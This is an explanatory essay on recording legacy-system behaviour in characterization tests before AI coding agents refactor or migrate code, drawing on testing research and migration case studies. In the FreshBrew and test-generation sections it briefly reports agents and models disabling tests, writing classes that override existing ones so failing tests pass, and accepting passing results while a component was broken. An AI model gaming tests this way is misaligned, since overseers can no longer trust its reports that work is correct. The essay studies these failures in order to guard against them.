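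### Results that vary between runs

A golden master that contains today's date will fail tomorrow. Before trusting a recording, the team should repeat it several times on the unchanged code, preferably on different days and machines, and look at what differs.

Some causes of flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, are easy to overlook. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a system that repairs such tests. Of the repairs developers accepted, 65 (33%) dealt with collections that return items in no fixed order. Others involved timestamps, tasks that finish in an unpredictable order, and data that one test changes while another is using it. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) also lists random numbers and floating-point arithmetic as causes.

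One remedy for this variation is to have the test give the program a fixed clock or a random generator with a fixed seed. A testing tool for Scratch, a programming environment in which most projects are simple games, fixes the seed by replacing the random function while the program runs. But according to *Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* (2022), results still depended on timing, because Scratch can't interrupt a batch of scripts that overruns its allotted time.

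The other remedy is to clean the output before comparing it. ApprovalTests.cpp's *Scrubbers* documents functions that take the output text and return a stable version, for example by deleting a troublesome line or replacing every date with a placeholder. Cleaning the output needs no seam, so it is often quicker in legacy code.

Cleaning also removes information. Suppose a late notice gives the customer 30 days to pay and prints the due date. If the test replaces all dates with a placeholder, an agent could change 30 days to 3 and the test would still pass. With a fixed clock, the due date stays in the comparison and the test fails. Sorting a list before comparing it can similarly hide a change in the order customers see. It is better to fix the clock where a seam allows it and to scrub only meaningless values, such as random identifiers. Numbered placeholders work best for these, because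 the test still fails if an invoice and its payment no longer have the same identifier.

### A test that has never failed

Once the recorded tests pass repeatedly on the old code, it is tempting to stop. In November 2025, the programmer and author Mark Seemann argued on the ploeh blog that such tests are still weak evidence. A passing test is supposed to mean that the code behaves as recorded, but it may also mean that the test can't fail. Nobody can distinguish between the two by watching it pass again. Seemann says that programmers write assertions that are always true "with surprising regularity." A mistake of this kind could look like this:

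```python
def test_late_fee_on_133_70():
    expected = late_fee(13370)
    assert late_fee(13370) == expected
```

This test compares the function with itself, so it passes on the old code, on the agent's version and even on a version that charges every customer the wrong amount.

For new code, programmers can guard against this by writing the test first and watching it fail before the feature exists. In legacy code, the behavior already exists, so a correct test passes right away. Feathers' recipe gets around this by starting with a false assertion, but Seemann is uneasy about its later step, in which the programmer edits the failing test until it passes. That edit could itself turn a real check into an empty one. Seemann sometimes uses a different recipe, which changes the code instead of the test:

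1. Write a test with the assertion believed to be correct.
2. Run it and see it pass.
3. Sabotage the code so that the assertion should fail, taking one assertion at a time.
4. Run the test and see it fail.
5. Undo the sabotage.
6. Run the test again and see it pass.
7. Repeat for the next test.

Seemann shows how to check a characterization test by deliberately breaking the code it covers. His example is a class that stores restaurant reservations and emails the guests. The test changes the name on a reservation, then checks that the database stand-in holds the new version, that the email stand-in received an update notice, and that it did not receive the message meant for a changed email address. The test passed immediately. Seemann then disabled the line that saves the reservation, the line that sends the notice, and half of the condition that restricts the email-change message, one at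 a time. Each time, he confirmed that the intended assertion had failed, since a test can also fail for an unrelated reason. The third change is the most instructive, because a check that something does *not* happen can very easily pass by accident.

Seemann argues from one worked example and doesn't measure how often the recipe exposes a bad test. The logic seems sound, but the result depends on the sabotage chosen. If someone makes `late_fee` return zero for every balance, both original tests fail, including the one at $133.37, which can't distinguish truncation from rounding. If they replace the truncation with rounding instead, that test still passes, which exposes its weakness. The sabotage should therefore resemble a mistake an agent could plausibly make. Sabotaging the code by hand to check thousands of stored results is impractical, but tools that plant many small faults automatically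 can do much of the work.

### Personal data and the commit

Production records make realistic inputs, but they often describe real people, so copying them is risky, as the facts behind the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) show. After a server failure in April 2018, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but kept the copy. In September 2019, an "ethical hacker" told Digi that he had gained access to data on around 322,000 people and sent a line from the test database as proof. The data protection authority found that Digi had stored the test data without a purpose for nearly 18 months and fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000).

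The court held that copying customer data to run tests can be compatible with the purpose for which a company collected the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling in CJEU Case C-77/21 on GDPR purpose and storage limitation regulation*. However, the company may not keep the copy for longer than the testing requires, as Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles* explains.

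That limit fits badly with characterization tests, which stay in a project as long as the code does. Version control also keeps copies of deleted files. When an agent reads a test file, the file's contents become part of the prompt, which often goes to an outside company. It is safer to use production records only to learn which combinations occur, then invent customers with the same features. Each invented customer has to keep whatever made the original useful as a test. For example, an apostrophe in a name may trigger an odd branch, and replacing the name with "Customer 1" would lose that case.

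Once the inputs are clean, the team puts the tests, the stored results and any small edits needed for seams in a separate commit. Anyone can later return to that commit and confirm that every test passes on the old logic. Seemann notes in the commit message that he has seen all the new assertions fail, because the project's history would not otherwise show it. The agent starts from this commit. If it wrote the tests along with its edit, as agents often do, the tests could record the edited code's result, such as `late_fee(13370) == 201`, and pass.

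### Designs that build the step in

*RefAgent* (Oueslati, Lamothe and Khomh, 2025) describes a system that refactors Java programs using several language-model agents, which plan, rewrite, compile and test one class at a time. Before any rewriting, the testing agent uses a dependency tool to find the developers' tests related to the class. It then runs EvoSuite, an established test generator that does not use a language model, to create more tests from the original program. If a test fails after the rewrite, the system sends the failure back to the agent that wrote the code, for up to 20 rounds. If the class still fails, the system leaves it unrefactored.

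With GPT-4o, the system reached a median unit-test pass rate of 90% on eight open-source projects, compared with 44.5% for a single model that made one attempt. The rate climbed over the first dozen rounds and then leveled off, so the repeated feedback evidently helped. But Oueslati and colleagues never ran the system without the EvoSuite tests, so the results don't show how much the recorded behavior contributed. The models are also old now, and the experiment included only classes short enough to fit in a small prompt, which excludes the very large classes typical of legacy systems.

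*AgentModernize* (2026), a design for translating legacy systems into modern services, avoids recording the old program's output. Its agents derive a specification from the old code, configuration files, database layouts and documents, then generate the expected results from that specification. The paper justifies this as a way to avoid the circularity of testing a translation against itself. The concern is fair if the aim is to find old faults, since a faithful translation will copy them and tests based on a recording will still pass. It is less convincing if the aim is to detect changes, because the old and new programs are separate and comparing them is not circular. A model that misreads the old code while deriving the specification can also produce a wrong expected value, whereas a recording contains the old program's actual output.

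*Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) makes characterization a condition for later work. In its framework, ordinary program code controls the workflow, and the language model can move to the next step only when a check called a guard accepts its output. An appendix applies this to legacy systems in three phases. The first maps the program's dependencies and entry points. In the second, a guard runs each proposed test on the unmodified code and rejects any that fails, with a message that the test is incorrect. Another guard requires the tests to cover at least 80% of lines by default. Code that is difficult to test goes to a person. In the third phase, the accepted tests become guards that every later change must pass.

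This is close to the rule under discussion, in a form a machine can enforce, but it is only a sketch. Thompson tested the general framework with 13 models on three small code-generation tasks, none of which involved a legacy system. The guards in the second phase also have the weakness that Seemann describes, because they require a test to pass on the old code but never to fail on a broken version. The late-fee test that compares the function with itself would satisfy them and even raise the coverage. The third phase logs planted faults that no test detected, which would expose such a test, but it does not require anyone to improve the tests before the agent starts editing.

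## Recording systems that can only be run as a whole

Many of the systems that calculate fees and benefits at banks, insurers and government agencies don't let a test call a single function, such as `late_fee`, with one balance and read the answer. They often run on mainframes (large central computers) and use COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. COBOL programmers divide a program into named blocks called paragraphs, which take no arguments and return no value. Paragraphs read and change variables that the whole program shares, so the result of one may depend on what dozens of others did before it. The program may also be one step in a nightly chain of jobs, each reading files that an earlier job wrote.

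Recording what enters and leaves such a program as a whole, without changing its code, is often easier than looking for seams inside it. This is especially useful in a migration to another language, because tests of the old program's internal parts won't run on the new version.

### Recording and replaying a night's work

For a nightly job, the procedure looks roughly like this:

1. Just before the run, copy the database and every file the jobs will read.
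2. Save the other inputs, including the day's transactions, the run date and any replies from outside systems.
3. Let the old version run, then save its output files, its reports and the final state of the database.
4. Restore the starting state on a test machine, set the recorded date and run the old version again.
5. Restore the starting state once more and run the new version.
6. Compare the outputs field by field.

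Rerunning the old version on the recorded inputs checks the recording. If the output differs from the original night's output, the recording is probably missing an input, and a comparison with the new version would be misleading.

Cloud providers sell tools for much of this. AWS's *Testing* guide describes capturing input and output data sets on the mainframe, replaying them on the new system and comparing the results. Microsoft describes TestMatch, a tool that records users' terminal sessions on the mainframe, replays them on the new system and compares the screens.

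An outside system, such as another bank, may not give the same reply to the same request twice, so a test can't rely on live replies. In *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) store the replies in order on what they call a tape. Each time the program makes an outside request, the test supplies the next matching reply. If none is left, the replay fails.

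The comparison has to understand the file format. Mainframe files often have no separators between fields, so programs find each field by its position:

```
0004711SMITH     0000200
```

In this record, the first seven characters are the account number, the next ten are the name and the last seven are the fee in cents. An ordinary text comparison would show only that the line differs. A tool configured with the record layout can report that the fee on account 4711 rose from 200 to 201 cents, and that 40,000 other fees also rose by a cent. It can also ignore a timestamp while still comparing the rest of the record.

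### Running both versions on live work

In parallel running, both versions process the same live work, but only the old version's results are used. The old system sends the payments and letters, while the team blocks the new system's outgoing connections and compares the two sets of results each day. Once the team can explain every remaining difference, it switches over. Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues note in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) that companies often have to run both systems until they are confident enough to move traffic to the replacement. In its account of AI-assisted modernization, the software consultancy Thoughtworks also includes a possible "dual run" before the switch.

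Parallel running covers inputs that nobody thought to record, and if the new system runs on its final hardware, the team can also see how that hardware handles real volumes. The main drawbacks are having to operate two systems and investigate the differences. One error can also cause many others. If the new version charges a cent too much on Monday, its balance will still be wrong on Tuesday, even if Tuesday's calculation is right. The team can prevent this by copying the old system's balances across every night, but then it won't see faults that take several days to build up. A sensible compromise is to reset most accounts each night and leave a sample to run without resets.

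### Differences that commonly hide

Some differences between the versions change an amount by only a cent or appear only on rare dates, so they are easy to miss. The examples below assume that the old program drops fractions of a cent, as `late_fee` does.

| Cause | Example | Old version | Faulty new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | Store a fee of $2.0055 in a field with two decimal places | $2.00 | $2.01, after rounding |
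| Binary arithmetic | Convert $1.15 to whole cents | 115 | 114, because 1.15 × 100 comes out slightly below 115 |
| Field width | Copy 12,345 into a four-digit field | 2345 | 12345 |
| Sort order | Sort the customer codes A7 and 7A | A7 first | 7A first |
| Leap year | One day's interest in 2028 on $10,000 at 3.65% a year | $0.99, dividing by 366 days | $1.00, dividing by 365 |

A COBOL programmer declares how many digits each variable holds, and storing a longer number normally drops the extra decimal places unless the code specifies rounding. A translator can easily miss this because it isn't visible in the line that does the calculation. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) describes a commercial tool that translates COBOL to Python and tries to prove mathematically that both versions give the same results. In August 2026, Blain ran 49 programs written by other people that the tool had "proved" equivalent.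 In 24 of them, the running COBOL and the Python had different values for at least one variable, mainly because the proof didn't account for truncation when a program stores a value. Blain has since changed the tool and has not repeated the check, but the result is a strong argument for running the old program rather than relying on a model of it.

Sort order depends on how a computer encodes characters. IBM mainframes use an encoding called EBCDIC, which puts letters before digits, while most other computers put digits first. Besides rearranging reports, this difference can cause errors in nightly jobs. Many of these jobs match records by reading two sorted files side by side, and they can skip customers if the files are in different orders.

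A team can miss this problem if it runs the old program somewhere other than the mainframe. In their October paper, Ferenczi and colleagues ran the COBOL on a workstation with a free compiler, GnuCOBOL, and they warn that encoding mismatches could go unnoticed. The new version may then match the old program's output on the workstation but differ from its output on the mainframe.

Faults in code that runs only on certain dates are harder to catch because that code may not run during the recording. In March, a bank's system doesn't close the year, reset the annual totals or print tax statements. If an agent breaks one of those jobs, the modified system's output will still match a recording made in March, and recording ten times as many March transactions won't help. Parallel running has the same gap unless it continues through the year-end.

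The best remedy is to keep recordings from important nights, such as December 31 and the last day of a quarter. If none exist, the team can set the old system's clock to that date and record what it does. This also works for future dates, such as February 29, 2028. However, the data has to fit the date. A year-end job may need twelve months of history, and a database copied in March with only the clock moved forward would produce unrealistic year-end results.

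### How teams have checked agent-led migrations

The two papers by Ferenczi and colleagues at American Express give the most detailed account of this method with agents. In July, they reported on three COBOL programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. A conventional tool, not a language model, translated each program to Java. Both versions then ran on the same generated inputs, with stand-ins for the databases and other outside systems. A fixed program compared which paragraphs ran, which outside operations took place and in what order, and the final values of the variables. When the versions disagreed, an agent could propose repairs to the translation tool, but it couldn't overrule the comparison.

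No input reached some of the paragraphs. For these, the agent proposed the same change to both programs, such as forcing a file read to return a particular value. On the largest program, the tests eventually covered 91.9% of the branches, and all 166 test cases agreed. The loop kept repairing the translation when cases disagreed, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Ferenczi and colleagues also point out that the comparison doesn't check for differences in floating-point rounding.

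The October paper applies a similar comparison to a program of 33,429 lines. Agents helped generate 849 test cases, which covered 78.1% of the branches and exposed 61 defects in the Java version. Replaying all the cases through both versions takes about 12 minutes, so it can be done after every substantial change.

Ferenczi and colleagues planted 450 faults in the Java, one at a time, to find out what the comparison would miss. The comparison detected 214 (47.6%). In the code that the tests reached, it caught all 83 deletions of file writes or calls to other paragraphs, but only 22 of 43 altered comparisons (such as `<` changed to `<=`) and none of the 35 changes to rounding or precision. The generated inputs rarely included the values at which such faults change the output. An edit like the one to `late_fee` could therefore have passed all 849 cases.

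For 36,362 file writes, the comparison checked that the write took place but not what the program wrote. It also left out every run that ended in an error, so it gives no evidence about how the new version handles bad input.

An agent can leave out much more when its work is checked less along the way. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, move 12 features of a shopping-mall management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#. More than 200 clients use the system. The agent got one attempt per feature, with no human feedback. Afterward, Alves ran both versions, compared the resulting database records and checked the business rules by reading the code.

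The new version reproduced 70% of the 331 rules and database operations, including 92% of those in simple features but only 47% of those in the two most complex features. Of the other 100, the agent left out 94 and implemented six badly. In one case, the old system emailed the people who had to approve a purchase request, but the new version saved the request without contacting them. A reviewer who reads only the new code could easily miss such an omission. A database comparison might also miss it, so the recording should include outgoing messages.

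Anthropic (2026) describes two migrations by its staff. Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to move Bun, a widely used JavaScript tool, from Zig to Rust in less than two weeks. The port produced about a million lines of code. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, and could check both versions from outside. The new version passed the whole suite before the merge, but 19 regressions appeared afterward, which the team has since fixed. Mike Krieger's project had few portable tests, so he had Claude run seven realistic scenarios through the old Python program and its TypeScript replacement and compare the outputs. Claude then wrote a larger set of tests and spent four nights running them and fixing what failed.

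These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, and neither system is a decades-old mainframe application. Still, 19 regressions after a perfect test run is a useful result, even if that is few for a million lines.

### Migration benchmarks

Benchmarks allow a fairer comparison between models, but the programs in COBOL benchmarks are tiny compared with real systems. *SEDCoT* (2026) uses 322 programs with a median length of 32 lines, and takes the expected behavior from GnuCOBOL's translation of each program into C. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) introduces a set of 143 matched COBOL and Java programs, apparently the first benchmark specifically for COBOL translation. Programs of this size have few of the shared files and nightly job chains that make whole-system recording necessary.

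*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compared a fixed sequence of steps with a workflow in which the model chose each next step. The fixed sequence was about as accurate and varied less between runs. A team therefore seems to lose little by making comparison with the old program a compulsory step of a migration.

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents move 228 whole open-source projects from Java 8 to newer versions. A migration counted as successful only if the project compiled, all its original tests passed unchanged, and the share of lines those tests executed fell by no more than five percentage points. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed the tests on 63.2% of projects when moving to Java 17, but met all three conditions on only 52.3%. Current models are much stronger, so the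 gap between the two figures is more informative than either score.

Part of that gap comes from agents that disabled tests, but an intact test can also pass while the program is broken. In one project, a component that tracked order shipments could no longer start. The application caught the error and wrote it to a log, so the test passed and the agent accepted the result. Only the drop in coverage revealed the fault. A recording of the whole system would have a good chance of catching this if it included the shipment records or the log.

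FreshBrew also shows that few projects have tests good enough for this kind of check. May and colleagues could measure coverage for 1,214 popular open-source projects, and only 284 of them had tests that ran at least half of the code.

### Expected results from a specification

*AgentModernize*, published in May 2026, divides its specification-based method among four agents. The first lists the business rules it finds in the old code. The second arranges them in a graph of operations, each with conditions that must hold before and after it. The third writes the new program from the graph. The fourth generates tests from the same graph and sends failures back for up to three rounds of correction.

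The evaluation used eight invented telecom and banking scenarios of 195 to 310 lines each. For scoring, a language model wrote separate tests from a list of rules that a person had reviewed. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the full system passed an average of 23.0% of these tests, compared with 12.4% for a single prompt. The correction rounds didn't raise the average, which was 23.8% without them. They helped in some scenarios and hurt in others, including a billing scenario where they fixed two rules and broke seven. With two stronger models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-codex, a single prompt did better than the full system.

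The extracted graph contained 92.3% of the rules on the reviewed list, so most of the failures arose when the agents turned the rules into code. But a rule missing from the graph will be missing from both the new program and the system's own tests, so those tests will still pass. The circularity that the design was meant to avoid has therefore moved to the extraction step. Blain acknowledges the same weakness in his tool, which reads the COBOL once and uses that reading for both sides of the proof, so the proof would not catch a misreading.

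A specification has advantages over a recording. One of the scenarios has a rule that blocks orders on suspended accounts, except orders to disconnect the service. A recording contains this exception only if somebody disconnected a suspended account during the recorded period. An agent reading the code can find the exception and the year-end rules at any time. A person can then read the rule and decide that it is wrong, whereas a recorded output doesn't show why it has that value. A specification is also the only option if the old system no longer runs, and the better one if the business wants the new system to behave differently.

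A recording is more reliable on exact values, such as truncated amounts, but it also carries old faults into the new system.

When the old system still runs, a team can combine the two methods by using the extracted rules to decide which cases to test, then running those cases through the old program to get the expected results. If the old program's output contradicts a rule, either the agent misread the code or the program has a fault, and a person should look at the contradiction before the migration continues. *AgentModernize* did not test this combination, and neither its checks nor its scoring took expected results from the old program.

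### TSB's migration in 2018

The British bank TSB shows how much harm a badly tested migration can do, though no AI agent was involved. TSB had been using the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, and in April 2018 it moved most of its services and customer data to a new platform over a single weekend. It had about 5.2 million customers and no practical way to return to the old platform afterward.

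Customers soon had trouble with internet and mobile banking, then with telephone lines and branches as they tried other ways to reach their money. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), TSB did not return to normal until December 10, 2018. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority later fined it a total of £48.65 million.

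Both regulators criticized the testing, along with the planning and the oversight of suppliers. TSB had planned to run the different types of test largely in sequence, but as the project fell behind, it ran some at the same time and changed the scope of others. Testing ended the day before the bank decided to go ahead. The new platform used two data centers that were supposed to work simultaneously, and TSB originally planned to test them that way. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB's technology staff informally agreed to test only one and didn't treat the change as a risk. Configuration errors between the two centers later locked customers out of online banking. The FCA thinks the original test would probably have found the problem.

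A field-by-field comparison of outputs would probably not have prevented most of this. The direct causes were largely problems of configuration, capacity and coding, and a system can calculate every balance correctly and still fail when thousands of people log in at once. Teams therefore need to run load tests on the actual production setup as well as replay recordings. It also helps to be able to return to the old code. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) recommends migrating one component at a time and running old and new code side by side during the transition, so that a failure affects only a small part of the system.

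## Having a language model write the tests

Recording a legacy system's behavior can take hundreds of tests, and a team that already uses a coding agent will probably want a language model to write them. Models handle the tedious parts well, such as creating a customer, an account and three unpaid invoices before each call. They have more trouble with the expected results. A model that receives only the code has no price list or contract to check against, so it tends to assert whatever the code seems to do.

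Researchers call this the oracle problem. A test that copies the code's behavior can't find faults that already exist, because the faulty program passes. But a characterization test is supposed to record existing behavior, so models' tendency to copy it could make them useful for writing these tests before an agent edits the code, provided that they copy accurately and from the right version.

### Generators that run the program

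Tools recorded program behavior long before language models could write tests. The manual for Randoop (2024), a generator for Java, describes a simple loop:

1. Randoop picks a method to call.
2. It picks arguments from the values that earlier tests produced.
3. It runs the call and looks at the result.
4. If the result breaks a general rule, such as the rule that every object equals itself, it saves an error-revealing test. Otherwise, it normally saves a regression test that asserts the current result.

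These regression tests are characterization tests under another name. In the manual's example, Randoop checks whether an empty set contains the number 100, records the result, false, and generates a test that asserts it. The manual recommends running such tests after every change and investigating any failure. Once the programmer understands the failures and wants to keep the new behavior, Randoop can generate a new set of tests.

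When a method throws an exception, Randoop by default treats the exception as correct, because the test may have misused the method. For example, a binary search may fail on an unsorted list because it requires a sorted one. This is a sensible default, but if a fault caused the exception, the test will fail when someone fixes the fault.

EvoSuite, the generator that RefAgent runs before rewriting a class, searches for good tests more systematically by evolving whole test suites and favoring those that execute more branches of the code. It then plants small faults in the program and keeps the assertions that detect them. Fraser and Arcuri write in *EvoSuite* (2011) that these assertions "concisely summarize the current behavior."

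Both tools get their expected values by running the program, so the values are accurate unless the program's behavior varies from run to run. But neither tool has information about the program's purpose, and their tests are hard to read, with names like `test0` and `var0`. A language model can write a test called `suspended_account_can_still_cancel` with realistic data, but it may predict the expected value instead of running the program to observe it.

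### Whether models follow the code

Some researchers hoped that language models would solve the oracle problem by inferring what code should do from names, comments and familiar patterns. But most generators give the model little besides the code to infer this from. Of the 20 model-based approaches to generating oracles covered by the survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 75% include the program under test in the prompt, while only 30% include a specification and 20% documentation.

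Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested whether language models evaluate assertions against the intended behavior of code, using examples from 24 Java projects. They gave four models a piece of code and a test with a correct assertion, and asked if the assertion was right. In some cases they first put a small fault into the code. A model that evaluated the assertion against the intended behavior would accept it either way. All four models accepted it less often when the code was faulty. One model explained a rejection by stating that the method "is expected to return -2," which it had derived from the code rather than from any statement of intent.

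A later version of the paper repeats the experiment with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model. Given the whole class and its documentation, the model accepted 92.5% of the correct assertions when the code was correct and 65.4% when it was faulty. Explicitly warning an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that the code might be buggy made little difference. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that models are mainly useful for regression testing unless the code has meaningful names.

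I would put it more cautiously for characterization, since the same numbers show that models don't follow the code very closely either.

 

When code is faulty, an assertion of the intended behavior contradicts what the program does, so a model that judged assertions only by the code's actual behavior would have rejected all of them. GPT-5-mini accepted about two-thirds. Its answers mixed what the code did with what it probably should have done, and a characterization test needs only what the code did.

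The models made similar mistakes when they wrote assertions themselves. When GPT-4o-mini was given correct code and the whole class, 93.8% of its assertions compiled but only 77.0% passed, so about one in six was valid Java that didn't match the running program. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that only 56% to 59% of the tests from a plain model passed. Some models also tried to make failing tests pass by writing new classes that overrode existing ones. A test that runs against such a class records the behavior of the model's code instead of the old system's.

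### Tests written after faulty code

An agent often writes its tests in the same session as its change. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this weakens the tests. They had five models solve short programming tasks and kept wrong solutions, preferring those whose faults were hardest to detect. Each model then wrote tests twice, once continuing a conversation that already contained the faulty solution and once in a new conversation with only the task description.

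A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the description detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code detected about 14%. Both sets executed 95% to 99% of the lines on average, so a coverage report would have shown almost no difference.

The description lost most of its value once the model had the code. In a related comparison, adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average, and then removing the description lowered it by only another 1.9 points. Prompting the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't close the gap.

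These tasks were small and self-contained, and they had clear descriptions, which legacy systems rarely have. Still, the result suggests that tests for a new feature should be based on the request and written before the model writes the feature, and that tests for behavior that must stay the same should be based on the code as it was before the edit.

### Fault-enforcing tests

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examines what happens when a team accepts tests generated from a faulty change. The study used 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

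They made 60,780 small changes to the code around these pull requests, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or changing a constant. They discarded every change that the project's own tests detected, since a team would presumably have caught it. They kept a remaining change only if a language model, shown both versions of the code, could write a test that told them apart within eight attempts. This removed most changes that made no practical difference. The remaining faults were ones a project would have merged but some test could have caught.

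Claude Haiku 4.5 then played the part of the developer's test generator. It received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed on the faulty code. Charoosaei and colleagues ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code, which gives four possible outcomes:

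| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A fault-enforcing test expects the faulty behavior. It looks harmless when the model writes it because it passes, and it fails only when someone fixes the fault. An example would be a late-fee test, recorded after the agent's edit, that expects the faulty result of 201 cents.

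In SciPy pull request 20284, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that this call should raise an error. A reviewer who knows the library might find this odd, but the test passes and its assertion matches the code. Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests.

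Every test in the experiment came from code that already contained a fault, so the 8% to 17% shares of tests that protect a fault don't apply to generated tests in general. The shares are also imprecise, particularly for SciPy, where the 95% interval runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. But fault-enforcing tests clearly outnumbered fault-revealing ones in all three projects, by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5.

The rule for accepting tests explains part of this difference. Many generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. Meta's TestGen-LLM, for example, requires a test to build, pass reliably and increase coverage, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). Such a rule discards every fault-revealing test, because those tests fail on the faulty code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests in order to count them. If they had kept only the passing tests, about 21% of those in SciPy,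 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas would have been fault-enforcing.

### How long the tests keep protecting a fault

Charoosaei and colleagues next followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through the later pull requests of each project. At each pull request, they put the same fault into the newer code and ran the test on the code with and without the fault. By the end, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still passed only on the faulty code. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault.

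This persistence is partly due to the experiment's design, which reinserted the fault each time and never changed the test. The result therefore doesn't show how long real faults survive, but it does show that ordinary development rarely makes such a test harmless. At some later point, a developer-written test detected the fault in 36.3% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6.1% of the Qiskit cases and 7.6% of the pandas cases.

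A project may also collect several fault-enforcing tests. To simulate this, Charoosaei and colleagues moved through each project's history, adding one fault and its test at a time, up to 24 faults. At the end, generated tests still protected 83% to 92% of the planted faults. The other faults changed a test's result in at most 0.37% of runs. The projects' own tests detected at least 14% to 30% of the faults individually. Charoosaei and colleagues call this a deliberately adverse stress test, and real projects probably don't merge undetected faults so steadily.

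All the faults were artificial, and simple changes to operators and constants may not resemble the mistakes agents make. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. A stronger one might notice more faults, but it might also be better at producing a passing test as instructed, which would make the problem worse. No person reviewed the tests before the simulated merge. The three projects are mature and well maintained, so the shares could be quite different in a neglected billing system.

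### What recording first would change

Charoosaei and colleagues also ran the fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request. In 99.8% of the comparable cases, the earlier code did not have the behavior that the test enforced. This result matters more for characterization tests than the headline figures, because a test recorded from the earlier code could not have enforced that behavior.

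The percentage is unsurprising because the researchers planted each fault in the code from after the pull request. The check mainly rules out cases in which the fault happened to restore the old behavior. But an agent that makes a mistake and then writes tests is also working from code that already contains a fault, so the argument about order still applies.

The experiment doesn't show that earlier tests would have *caught* the faults. A test catches a fault only if it runs the affected code with an input for which the fault changes the result, and the projects' existing tests had missed all of these faults. If the pull request added a new function, there was no earlier behavior to record. Charoosaei and colleagues did not run a direct comparison, which would have the same model write one set of tests before each change and another after it, then count the faults each set detects.

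Recording first also does nothing about existing faults. The `boldtext` test for Feathers' `formatText` function, for example, is fault-enforcing by definition. But if the team records first, its characterization tests can enforce only faults that the system already had. People may have come to rely on those faults, while nobody yet relies on one that an agent has just introduced.

### Expectations that don't come from the code

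Models can also miss what is unusual about the code they are given. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) had eight models write tests for short Java and Python programs and kept the programs for which all of a model's tests passed. They then made a small edit to each program, producing 22,374 variants in total, and asked the model to write tests for the edited version in a new session.

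Some edits changed what the program did, for example by making a loop stop one step early. Others changed only how the code looked, for example by renaming a variable or adding an empty `else` block. In one case, the original program counted the distinct strings in a list, and the edited version ignored the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, but the edited program printed 9.

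After edits that changed behavior, an average of 66.5% of the new tests passed. Of the 23,977 that failed, 99% passed on the original program, which the model had not received in that session. Haroon and colleagues think the models were reproducing patterns from their training data. A model may also have taken the edit for a mistake and asserted what a sensible program would do instead of what the code did.

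Tests also failed after harmless edits. Only 78.9% passed, although the programs behaved as before. The models' choice of tests changed more after harmless edits than after edits that changed behavior. After a harmless edit, only 18.1% of the original tests had a match in the new suite, judged by the lines they executed, compared with 29.3% after an edit that changed behavior. The harmless edits were larger, averaging 2.4 lines instead of 1.0, so the models seem to have reacted more to the amount of changed text than to its meaning.

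These drops probably overstate the effect of the edits, because Haroon and colleagues started only from programs on which the model had scored perfectly, and a second attempt would probably have scored lower even without an edit. The comparison between the two kinds of edits is more reliable. It supports the claim about which tests the models wrote, but it doesn't show that appearance generally matters more than meaning, since pass rates fell further when behavior changed.

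The finding is still a warning for legacy code, where odd rules are common. Running a test on the old program exposes a wrong expected value but doesn't supply tests the model failed to write. In this study, the share of branches the tests executed fell from 76.1% to 60.6% after the behavior-changing edits.

### Working rules for generated tests

The model should write the tests before anyone edits the code. If an agent has already made changes, the team can return to the last commit before them and generate the tests there. The team should then keep those tests instead of asking for a new suite after every edit. A new suite may cover different behavior, and it will record anything the agent has just broken as expected behavior.

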